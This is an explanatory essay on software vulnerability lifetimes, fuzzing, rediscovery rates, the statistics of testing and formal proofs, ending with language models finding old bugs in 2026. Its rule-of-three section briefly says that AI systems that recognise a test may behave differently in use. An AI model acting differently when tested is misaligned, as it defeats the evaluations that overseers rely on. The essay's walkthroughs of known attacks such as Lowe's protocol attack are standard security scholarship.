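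Revizor could not yet test for Meltdown in 2021 because it could not handle the faults that a forbidden read causes, which the researchers expected to make the measurements too noisy. *Speculation at Fault*, by Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues, reported that none of the existing leakage contracts covered such faults either. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended Revizor to test the boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines. They ran almost 30 million random programs on six Intel and AMD processors over 88 machine-days. The tool detected Meltdown and the five other known types of leak that could appear in the setup, with only two false alarms.

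These tests relied partly on hindsight, because the researchers built each configuration around a situation in which at least one known leak could occur. In the configuration that exposed Meltdown, the generator inserted reads of kernel memory, the first step of the attack, into ordinary programs. The default set of instructions left out indirect jumps, so tests that used it could not have found the indirect-branch form of Spectre or its recent successors.

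But Revizor has also found leaks that nobody knew about, so hindsight can't explain all of its results. The 2025 tests exposed four such leaks. One let a virtual machine on a recent AMD processor read data that another virtual machine had used, one bit at a time. Another, found with the configuration built around Meltdown, let an ordinary program recover values that the kernel had recently stored. AMD published fixes for both but did not plan to fix the other two, because the leaked information isn't sensitive.

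Researchers in an earlier campaign needed faster tests to find two leaks, in string comparison and division. Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Hide and Seek with Spectres* that fewer than 0.5% of random combinations of program and input could expose a leak. By filtering out most of the rest early, they ran 130 million tests in 16 hours, which would have taken more than two months with the older version of the tool.

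Fuzzing depends on chance, so one successful run is weak evidence of how long a search normally takes. Böck gave a single time from one machine. Oleksenko and colleagues provided a better benchmark in 2025. They took the experiments that had exposed leaks and ran each one ten times with different random choices. The tool found 85% of the leaks within an hour and failed to find the leak in 4% of the runs. These figures cover only leaks the tool had already found at least once, so they don't show what share of all the leaks in a processor it would find.

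The method can also check repairs. Revizor had earlier discovered a leak involving division by zero, which led to a Linux kernel patch, according to Microsoft. Linux developers had nearly accepted a different patch before security researchers reviewed it. When Oleksenko and colleagues tried that patch, their tool detected that it didn't work. *AMuLeT* (2025) applies the same approach to simulated processors, so designers can test a defence before the chip is made.

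### Findable, but not found

A fuzzer can generate millions of inputs without help, but in each of these experiments a person had to decide what counted as a failure. Böck checked for a read outside a memory block, Jazzer for a remote lookup, and Revizor for a difference that the contract forbids. These signals became available at different times. The heartbeat standard defined Heartbleed's failure before OpenSSL contained the flaw. Muñoz and Mirosh described the failure behind Log4Shell in 2016, but a Java fuzzer with a detector for it came only after Log4Shell was disclosed. For Meltdown and Spectre, the contracts and the tools based on them came after the attacks.

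Heartbleed can therefore fairly be called findable with the tools of the day. That is only partly true of Log4Shell, because someone would have had to build the detector first, and it is false of the processor flaws for most of their lifetime.

The experiments give little evidence about whether someone *would* have found a flaw, because the experimenters had already chosen the right target. Address Sanitizer was free for most of the time that Heartbleed was in use, but nobody using it reported the flaw. Jazzer had been in OSS-Fuzz for nine months when Log4Shell became public. If the Log4j team had joined OSS-Fuzz in March 2021, Jazzer would have sent their library millions of strange messages, but it had no detector to report a remote lookup if one of them had triggered it.

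## Measurements of how long flaws survive and who reaches them first

The people who re-ran the search for Heartbleed or Spectre knew there was something to find. The best evidence of what happens when nobody knows is the record of thousands of reported flaws. Researchers have used it to measure how old flaws were when someone fixed them and how often two people found the same one. By these measurements, Heartbleed was fairly young, and Log4Shell was old but not extraordinarily so. Only the processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, lasted longer than almost anything on record.

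### How old flaws are when someone fixes them

Most software projects use version control, which records the date of every change. The record shows when a programmer fixed a flaw, but it's much harder to tell when the flaw first appeared, especially if the mistake was to leave something out. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated when each flaw entered the code by looking at the lines around its fix. They looked up when someone had last changed the lines that the fix removed and the lines next to those it added. Then they averaged the dates, giving more weight to changes that came up more often.

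In a check on 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already traced, the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days, but its estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years. It is therefore useful only for averages over many flaws.

The researchers applied it to 11 open source projects written mainly in C or C++, with 5,914 entries from the public vulnerability database. Flaws stayed in the code for an average of 4.1 years before someone fixed them, with a median of 3.0 years. Project averages ranged from 2.1 years for Chromium, the open source basis of Google's Chrome browser, to 8.7 years for the network tool tcpdump. The Linux kernel averaged 4.7 years and OpenSSL 7.1.

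Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's code for 826 days, or 2.3 years, about a third of the average lifetime of a flaw in that library. Nearly 60% of the flaws in the whole data set lasted longer. Log4Shell lasted about 8.4 years from the day the Log4j team accepted the vulnerable feature to the day it committed the fix, which puts it among the longest-lived fifth of flaws but not the longest-lived tenth. The comparison is rough because Log4j is written in Java.

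Meltdown and Spectre survived for around 20 years, while the longest-lived flaw with a traced origin in the data survived a little over 13. But the researchers left out Linux flaws older than the kernel's current change records because they couldn't date them, so the data would have missed some very old flaws even if people had reported them.

For all but the oldest 2% or so, the lifetimes followed an *exponential distribution*, the pattern of radioactive decay, in which a flaw's age doesn't affect its chance of being fixed. A flaw that has survived for eight years is as likely to be fixed within the next year as one that is a month old, with a chance of about 22%. The data therefore don't support the idea that a flaw which has escaped notice for years is unusually well hidden. The researchers also found no significant link between a flaw's type and its lifetime within the three largest projects,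 where memory errors like Heartbleed did not take significantly longer to find than other kinds.

Other studies give different ages, partly because they date a flaw's origin differently. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an earlier method, which counted only from the most recent change to the lines that a fix altered, underestimated the average age by almost a year. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports only that half of the flaws it studied stayed unfixed for more than a year. GitHub, the largest host of open source code, found that flaws often go undetected for more than four years, according to Help Net Security's *Open source vulnerabilities go undetected for over four years*.

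Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, traced each flaw by hand, but only in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. They examined fifteen versions released over seven years. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the code was just as old, so the old code had about as many flaws as its size would suggest. Half of the 87 were reported more than 2.6 years after that first version came out. The true median lifetime must be longer, because some of the flaws were older than that version and people might still report more of them.

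All these flaws ended up in public databases, but RAND, a US research institute, was able to study flaws that their finders had kept secret. Its data came from a private group, which RAND called BUSBY, whose members sold exploits for *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that the product's maker does not know about. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they were active in the "gray and white markets". *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reported that the group developed over 70% of its exploits within 31 days.

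The exploits then lasted 6.9 years on average, counted from the group's own discovery. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter survived for a decade or longer and another quarter for less than 18 months. Severe flaws did not come to light measurably sooner than minor ones, and neither did flaws in widely available programs compared with those in obscure ones, although severity and popularity might have been expected to draw attention to Heartbleed.

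### The quiet months after a release

Programmers expect reports of ordinary bugs to come soon after a release, then tail off as users find the obvious ones and developers fix them. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, tested whether vulnerabilities follow the same pattern. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and servers, and recorded when the first four exploitable vulnerabilities in each release became public.

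The researchers found the reverse of what they expected. The first vulnerability took a median of 110 days to appear, and in 62% of releases the wait for the first was longer than the wait from the first to the second. They called this initial quiet period the *honeymoon*.

In 77% of cases, the first flaw found also affected an earlier version, so it had gone unreported through at least one release. Clark and colleagues concluded that discovery depends more on how well people know a product than on how good its code is. They suggested three possible reasons why the second flaw comes faster, which they left to later work to separate. The second flaw may resemble the first, the tools built to find the first may help, or others may take the first report as a sign that the product is weak. Log4j fits this pattern well, as three further vulnerabilities followed Log4Shell within 18 days. Slow adoption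 of new releases may also matter, because few researchers examine software that hardly anyone runs yet.

The four measurements use different clocks, so it would be a mistake to read them as competing answers to one question.

| Study | What it covers | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 11 open source projects | Estimated date the flaw entered the code | Fix | Mean 4.1 years |
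| Ozment and Schechter | 87 old flaws in OpenBSD | Release of the first version studied | First report or repair | Median at least 2.6 years |
| Ablon, for RAND | Exploits held by one private group | The group's discovery | The flaw became public or the exploit stopped working | Mean 6.9 years |
| Clark and colleagues | 700 releases of 38 products | Release of that version | First public vulnerability | Median 110 days |

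### Only found flaws can be counted

Every average above leaves out flaws that nobody has found, because those flaws have no discovery date. The averages therefore depend on how people search, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose programmers add ten flaws to a product every year. The usual tests find the six easy ones a year later but never find the four hard ones. For ten years, anyone who studies the product's records sees six flaws a year, each one year old, and concludes that flaws survive for a year. In year 11, someone invents a tool that finds the hard ones. It uncovers all 40 from the previous ten years, aged one to ten years, while the usual tests find the six easy ones from year 10.

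| Year | Flaws found | Average age when found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.0 years | 0 |
| 11 | 46 | 4.9 years | 40 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.0 years | 4 |

The average flaw lifetime jumps almost fivefold in year 11, even though the programmers are making as many mistakes as before and the product has just become much safer. The one-year average from the first ten years was the misleading figure, because it left out four in every ten flaws.

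Something similar may have happened in the Linux kernel. Alexopoulos and colleagues quote a 2010 account in which a prominent kernel developer said that most of the holes then coming to light were "ancient vulnerabilities" that new static analysis tools had found. The developer thought this was good news because it meant programmers were fixing flaws faster than they were adding them.

In the researchers' own data, the average age of fixed flaws rose by about 43 days a year. They considered whether the same optimistic explanation applied, that programmers were clearing a backlog while adding few new flaws. If so, the distribution of ages should have changed shape as old flaws came to make up most of those fixed. It stretched but kept its shape, so the researchers thought it more likely that programmers were adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them, while the code as a whole grew older.

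The researchers also looked for the jump and fall in the example above. Modern fuzzers came into wide use for open source software around 2016, so they expected a surge of very old flaws followed by a decline. They compared memory errors in Linux, which fuzzers are good at finding, with other Linux flaws, and the two trends did not differ. One reason may be that fuzzing arrived in stages, and each new technique can produce its own small surge. The fuzzer syzkaller exposed a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzer later found more in the same code. The database also omits many flaws that fuzzers catch before a release, and including them would have lowered the average.

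Ozment and Schechter tried to estimate how many old flaws remained in OpenBSD. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second. They fitted seven models from reliability engineering, which predict how many faults are left from the lengthening gaps between failures, but only one predicted the data acceptably. According to that model, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws after seven and a half years, which implies that about 40 remained.

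The estimate assumes that people kept searching equally hard. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's old code, reports would have fallen in the same way even with many more flaws left, and Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports don't record how much effort went into the search. Earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods in a given piece of software. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and again concluded that the system had become more secure, but more years of reports don't remove the assumption about effort.

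The same caution applies to the ages of the flaws that language models found in 2025 and 2026, because a new search method is likely to find old flaws first.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, and several found Meltdown and Spectre within a year. If such overlap is common, an attacker may well already know about a flaw that a friendly researcher reports today. How common it is also matters to governments, which sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret for espionage and have to weigh the chance that others will find them.

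In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports, which many projects link to the first report of the same flaw. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Except in OpenSSL, they included only flaws of high or critical severity.

| Product | Share of flaws with a second discoverer |
|---|---|
| Android, 2015–2016 | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
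| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| OpenSSL | 3.4% (2 of 57) |

The rate for all four products together was 12.7%. RAND found a much lower rate for its private exploits. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a second discovery. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to the developers, even if one was Google's own automated fuzzing system. RAND could count a rediscovery only when a flaw in the group's collection became public. Its 5.7% figure is therefore closer to a minimum, because it would miss any flaw that an intelligence agency or another exploit seller had also found and kept secret.

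The flaws also differ. Google, for example, pays outsiders for flaws in Chrome and fuzzes the browser continuously, so many people search the same code with similar tools, and their discoveries overlap. BUSBY's collection contains flaws that skilled specialists thought worth turning into exploits. A flaw that any fuzzer would find is of little use to someone who hopes to exploit it for years, so the group may have preferred obscure ones, although Ablon's data can't confirm how it chose.

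The limited time for counting duplicates has the opposite effect. The count stops once the fix is public, because nobody earns credit for reporting a flaw that everyone knows. Codenomicon found Heartbleed two days after Google had told OpenSSL about it. If OpenSSL had published a fix in between, the records would show only one discoverer. The cutoff also makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that over 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. People may tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, but a count that stops at the fix would favour short gaps even if they didn't.

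These rates also depend on record-keeping. OpenSSL's low rate comes from only two cases, and its database did not link duplicate reports, so the researchers could count only flaws for which it credited several people. An earlier study had put Chrome's rate at 4.6%, less than half the later estimate. The original version of *Taking Stock* gave higher figures, including 12.57% for Chrome within 60 days. The researchers lowered their estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points after finding that some duplicates came from the same person, or Google's fuzzing system, reporting a flaw twice.

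RAND's data has a different weakness. Böck, who had found Heartbleed again with a fuzzer two years earlier, objected that a company with an interest in the answer had supplied the data. A low collision rate suits anyone who sells secret exploits, and companies whose data showed a high rate could decline to share it. He accepted the seven-year lifetime as a fair description of the 207 flaws RAND had analysed, but thought the collision rate "much more problematic".

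I would not pick a single rediscovery rate from these measurements. For heavily searched products, a rate of at least one in ten within the short life of a report seems well supported. For flaws that experts hold in secret, RAND's few per cent a year is the best available estimate, but it is a lower bound based on one supplier.

### Use before disclosure

RAND's exploits show that people can know about a flaw for years before its maker does, so the first person to report a flaw isn't necessarily the first to find it. Leaks occasionally make it possible to check whether others also found a secretly held flaw. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that others had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and that it had a fix. They rightly warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery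 rate, since nobody outside the agency knows what else it had.

The main evidence on Heartbleed comes from *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2014), which estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. The paper also includes the search of recorded traffic that BetaNews reported, which found no attack from before the disclosure.

A selective attacker could easily have escaped that search. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half a million sites were vulnerable and researchers had complete recordings from three of them. An attacker who tried every site would appear in the recordings. One who attacked 1,000 sites chosen at random would have a 0.6% chance of appearing, and one who chose a few embassies or banks would have almost no chance.

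The Cyber Safety Review Board found no exploitation of Log4Shell before 1 December 2021, a week after the engineer's report. This is stronger evidence than the Heartbleed search produced, partly because a Log4Shell attack leaves more traces. The attacker's text often ends up in the log, and the victim's machine has to contact a server that the attacker controls. After the disclosure, thousands of companies had reason to search their old logs for that text. A rare, targeted attack could still have gone unnoticed, particularly because few organisations keep eight years of logs.

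Meltdown and Spectre leave no such text, so a search of old logs would find nothing whether or not anyone had used them.

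## What test results can prove when an attacker picks the input

The survival statistics describe flaws that people eventually found. On the day of a release, a company has only the record of the tests its product passed. That record shows that the product is secure only if three premises hold:

1. *Inputs*: the tests covered every kind of input the product will receive.
2. *Oracle*: the test oracle registers every kind of failure that matters.
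3. *Property*: somebody has written down every rule the product must obey, because an oracle can only check rules that someone thought of.

Ordinary users rarely violate these premises, since they mostly send inputs the makers expected, but an attacker looks for inputs that violate them and needs to find only one.

| Flaw | Did tests send the triggering input? | Would the usual oracle have registered the failure? | Had anyone written down the broken rule? |
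|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | No | Only if the tester expected no reply | Yes, in the heartbeat standard |
| Log4Shell | Probably not in a logged message | No | No, the documentation described the feature |
| Meltdown | Almost certainly | No, it compared registers and memory | In part |
| Spectre | Yes, constantly | No | No |

Tests missed Heartbleed because they lacked the right input. A rule already forbade any reply to a message with a false length, so one well-chosen message would have exposed the flaw. With Log4Shell and Spectre, testers had no such rule to check, because nobody had required that logged text never trigger a connection or that work the processor discarded stay secret.

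Meltdown is harder to classify. Everyone agreed that an ordinary program must not read the kernel's memory, and by that rule the oracle failed, because it checked only the official results. But Intel's reply to Horn's team suggests that chip makers took the rule to cover only official results, in which case Meltdown belongs with Spectre.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs in some distribution, and a tester draws *n* inputs from that distribution at random. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, then

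(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 passes and no failures, the tester can put the failure rate below 0.3%, and after a million passes below three in a million. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20.

The bound holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled. It also assumes that the oracle catches every failure and that the program behaves the same in tests as in use. The second assumption is not safe for AI systems that can recognise a test. Even within a bound of three in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day, as a popular AI model might, could fail 3,000 times a day.

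The computer scientist Marcel Böhme (2023) explains fuzzing with a tiny program that reads four characters and crashes only if they spell "bad!". Each character can take 256 values, so a random input triggers the crash with a probability of 1 in 2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has a 0.02% chance of seeing the crash, and would need about 13 billion for a 95% chance. If all million inputs pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that random inputs crash the program less than three times in a million. That bound is correct, since the true rate is more than 10,000 times lower. The program is still insecure, because an attacker who knows the word can crash it on the first try.

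The failure rate depends even more on how inputs are chosen when honest users never send the input that triggers the flaw. OpenSSL's heartbeat code practically never failed in ordinary traffic. But if a tester had taken the valid "bird" request and filled its two-byte length field at random, the code would have returned bytes from outside the message for any value above 20, which is 99.97% of the possible values.

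An attacker succeeds if a single failing input exists and the attacker can find it, so passed tests alone can guarantee security only if they cover every input. Böhme's program can be tested this way, since his machine generates all four billion possible inputs in 6.3 seconds. At that speed, trying every 16-character input would take more than 10^22 years, and even the shortest valid heartbeat message is 19 bytes long.

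Testers can do better than random search. If a fuzzer starts from "bad?" and changes one random character at a time, it needs about 1,000 attempts to find the crash. If it starts from a random input but keeps any change that reaches new code, it needs about 10,000, which takes Böhme's machine 150 microseconds. Keeping those changes helps because the program checks the characters one by one, so each correct guess opens a new branch. If the program compared all four at once, a partly correct guess would reach no new code. The fuzzer gains its advantage by departing from the distribution of inputs that ordinary users would produce, so the number of tests passed no longer bounds how often those users will see a failure.

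### Why nobody can test an aircraft computer for long enough

By 1993, reliability engineers had found limits to what passing tests can prove, even without considering attackers. They wanted to know whether testing could show that the software in an aircraft or a nuclear plant fails rarely enough. Inputs to those systems come from the weather, the machinery and the crew, which is an easier case than when an attacker chooses them.

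Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy can expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes three billion flights without a failure, or 3.4 million years of testing one copy.

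A one-in-a-billion target is strict because rare failures add up over heavy use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a similar requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculated that even if a critical system met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

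Engineers hoped to avoid the wait by removing one bug after another, recording how the failure rate fell, and projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data from an experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the aircraft requirement is equivalent to about 3 failures per 10^15 inputs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to cause a failure they could investigate.

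Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures come to light early. The remaining faults are rarer, so repairing each one improves the product less. In tests of a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly affects reliability, but it may matter a great deal for security, because an attacker who works out what triggers it doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance.

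They also derived a simple rule for an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing: it has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Showing that a program will probably last a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of running without failure, unless the observer had good reason to trust it beforehand. Such reasons are scarce. Even if a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of calculation leaves a one in twelve chance that the next will be unsuccessful.

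Engineers can test a bridge or an engine by overloading it. If a bridge carries 100 tonnes, they can trust it with 50, because small changes in load have small effects. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software has no such continuity. OpenSSL's correct answer to a claimed length of 4 was no evidence that it would handle a claimed length of 500 correctly.

Another idea was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. If their mistakes were independent, three mediocre versions could make an excellent system. Both 1993 papers rejected that assumption. Experiments had shown that separately written versions fail together more often than chance would predict, and Littlewood and Strigini gave one reason, that some inputs are difficult for everybody. The heartbeat length may have been one of these, since the programmers of GnuTLS, a different library,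 also got the length comparison wrong, though harmlessly.

These limits have exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect the whole test to take 1.3 years, but they doubted that real systems would meet such conditions. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he agreed that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. He also argued that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such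 testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

### Counting species of behavior

A fuzzer that runs for a week without a crash may have tried nearly everything it can, or it may have barely started. Its user can't tell which from the number of passes, because a million inputs may all have made the program do much the same thing.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate what they have missed from the species they caught exactly once. If there are many of these, the next trap will probably contain a new species. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. The chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly the number of paths that only one input has taken, divided by the number of inputs so far.

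He tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images, using the fuzzer afl and Address Sanitizer.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that only one input had taken | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Inputs needed, on average, for one more path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
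| Estimated share of paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

The full first day of testing was worthwhile, but six more days raised the share to only 99.7%. An input that exposes an undiscovered crash would also count as a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability is at most the estimated chance that it finds a new path. Böhme argues that testing can therefore show, with a stated probability, that bugs are absent.

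He says the figures apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its starting examples and to failures that its detector can register, which in libjpeg-turbo's case are memory errors. A fuzzer that never sends a false length can reach 99.7% of its paths and still miss Heartbleed, because a missing check adds neither a path to count nor code to cover.

The estimates can also be too low for fuzzers that learn. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, afl had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted that this would rise to 71.7% in another five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%, because afl builds on its discoveries and had made a sudden advance. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later research showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for this type of fuzzer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum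 Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that the estimates are also hard to check, because nobody can work out from a real program's code how much of it a fuzzer could ever reach.

### The price of one more bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what a company gains by adding machines, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open source programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, and the bug after that requires multiplying it again.

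For example, suppose a random input triggers bug A once in a million tries, bug B once in ten million and bug C once in 100 million, and a machine tries a million inputs an hour. One machine finds A in about an hour. Finding B within an hour takes ten machines, and finding C takes 100. Anyone who only wants to find A again can do it in about 36 seconds with those 100 machines.

Böhme and Falk simulated larger and larger clusters by taking recorded runs and compressing the timings as if more machines had done the work. They assumed that the machines would cooperate without any loss. Real clusters lose some time to coordination, so finding a new bug probably takes more computing power than they estimated.

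This result is partly good news for defenders. In the paper's example, Google's fuzzers have stopped finding new bugs on 25,000 machines, so Google runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same setup would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month, which few attackers could afford.

This reassurance depends on the attacker using the same setup as the testers. Different starting examples or a different detector can make other bugs easy to find. Jazzer, for example, needed a detector for remote lookups, rather than more machines, to find Log4Shell. An attacker can also read the code, as the researcher Neel Mehta did to find Heartbleed, and the effort that takes has little to do with how rarely a random message triggers the flaw.

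### Programming Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Anderson and Needham of Cambridge University, is a classic account of why ordinary testing falls short in computer security. It examines *cryptographic protocols*, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove their identities and agree on keys. Most consist of only two to five messages, yet errors had survived for years in well-known protocols. Anderson and Needham blamed the presence of an opponent who can alter messages at will. Reliable software has to cope with Murphy's computer, on which whatever can go wrong eventually does, but a protocol has to cope with a network under hostile control, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

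In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted customers to be able to withdraw cash while its mainframes were busy at night, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. A criminal with a card-writing machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's and left the PIN unchanged. The cash machine accepted his PIN and paid him from the other person's account. No honest customer has a card that combines one person's PIN with another's account, so years of correct withdrawals gave no evidence of how the system would handle such a card.

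Needham had made a mistake of this sort himself. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two people, Alice and Bob, identify each other with random numbers. Each encrypts a number with the other's *public key*, which anyone can use to lock a message but only its owner can unlock. Whoever sends the right number back must therefore be the owner. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack that works when Alice contacts a dishonest person, Charlie:

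1. Alice sends Charlie her name and a random number. Charlie unlocks the message, locks it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, who thinks Alice is calling.
2. Bob replies with Alice's number and a new one of his own, locked with Alice's key. Charlie can't read this, so he passes it on to Alice.
3. Alice believes that the reply came from Charlie. She unlocks it and sends him the new number, locked with his key.
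4. Charlie unlocks the number and sends it to Bob, who is now convinced that he is talking to Alice.

If Bob's reply had included his name, Alice would have noticed that it didn't come from Charlie. The flaw had gone unreported for 17 years. Another protocol, published by Denning and Sacco in 1982, had a flaw that lasted 12 years.

Paulson (2022) remembers in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham was annoyed by Lowe's discovery, with some justification. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network but is not a member of it, while the attack requires Charlie to be a member with his own key. The protocol may well have done what its designers claimed under their assumptions. But real networks have dishonest members, so people who used the protocol there relied on an assumption that no longer held.

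Anderson and Needham mainly advised designers to be explicit, by putting names into messages and writing down their goals, their starting assumptions and any property of the encryption that an opponent could use. They had noticed that when researchers analysed protocols with formal logic, most of the work was translating the protocol into precise statements, after which a bug was usually obvious. Being explicit helps with the property premise in a way that testing cannot.

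### What safe languages and proofs remove

Instead of relying on tests, engineers can write in a language that makes some mistakes impossible, or prove mathematically that a program is correct for every input.

In a *memory-safe* language such as Java or Rust, the program checks every access to a list, such as a buffer, and stops if the position is outside it. This prevents all out-of-bounds reads, including ones nobody has tested for. It would have prevented Heartbleed's full 64 KB leak, because the read could not have continued past the buffer for incoming data. It might not have prevented smaller leaks from inside that buffer. If a Rust or Java programmer had reused a buffer as OpenSSL did and trusted the claimed length, the program would still have leaked the remains of earlier messages without reading outside the buffer. Safe languages do make it easy to give a function only the part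 of the buffer that holds the current message, which would have prevented these leaks too.

Memory safety would not have prevented the other three flaws. Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language, and Log4Shell involved no invalid memory access. Spectre is a harder case, because a safe language inserts a check before each access, and the processor can continue past such a check before it finishes. Kocher and colleagues wrote their browser attack in JavaScript, which is also memory-safe. Meltdown, too, gets its secret from work that the processor discards, before any rule of the language applies.

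A proof can cover every input instead of a sample. Böhme's four-character program has only five paths, and a tool that examines each one can establish what happens for all 4.3 billion inputs. Larger programs have far too many paths for this, so researchers write a mathematical proof and have a computer check it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this would work for realistic software. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problem yet existed.

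It is possible to prove that a real program meets its specification, at least if the program is small. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, does what its specification requires. The proof rules out the memory errors that fuzzers look for, whatever input an attacker picks. An attempt to prove that OpenSSL's heartbeat code met the heartbeat standard would have failed at the missing length check.

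Littlewood and Strigini's other warning has held up better. They wrote that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. The seL4 proof describes the processor by its architecture, as registers and memory that change one instruction at a time. It leaves out predicted branches and instructions the processor runs and then discards, so a kernel proven never to read outside its limits can still do so on a real chip after a wrong prediction, even though the proof is valid. When the seL4 researchers later proved that the kernel keeps one program's data from another, they excluded leaks through timing, which Spectre attacks usually rely on.

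Adding the missing behavior to the description can narrow the gap. The speculation contracts behind Revizor do this for processors. A programmer can try to prove that a program leaks no secrets on any chip that obeys a given contract, but whether a particular chip obeys it still has to be tested.

Log4Shell would have survived even a perfect proof that Log4j matched its documentation, because the documentation described the dangerous feature.

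## Language models searching old code in 2025 and 2026

Neel Mehta found Heartbleed by reading OpenSSL's code line by line, which few people have the skill or patience to do for long. By 2026, security researchers were using large language models for much of this reading. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and code, and they can use tools and work through long tasks. If flaws survive for years mainly because nobody looks for them in the right way, a new way of looking that takes little human effort should turn up old flaws quickly.

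### Old flaws that surfaced in 2026

The oldest flaw to attract wide attention was in OpenBSD, the operating system whose flaws Ozment and Schechter had counted. Anthropic found it with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The bug dated from 1998 and could crash the operating system, according to *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Niels Provos checked whether the mistake was his and found that he had written the code 27 years earlier as a doctoral student. He thought most hackers would have skipped it, assuming that others had already searched it for flaws.

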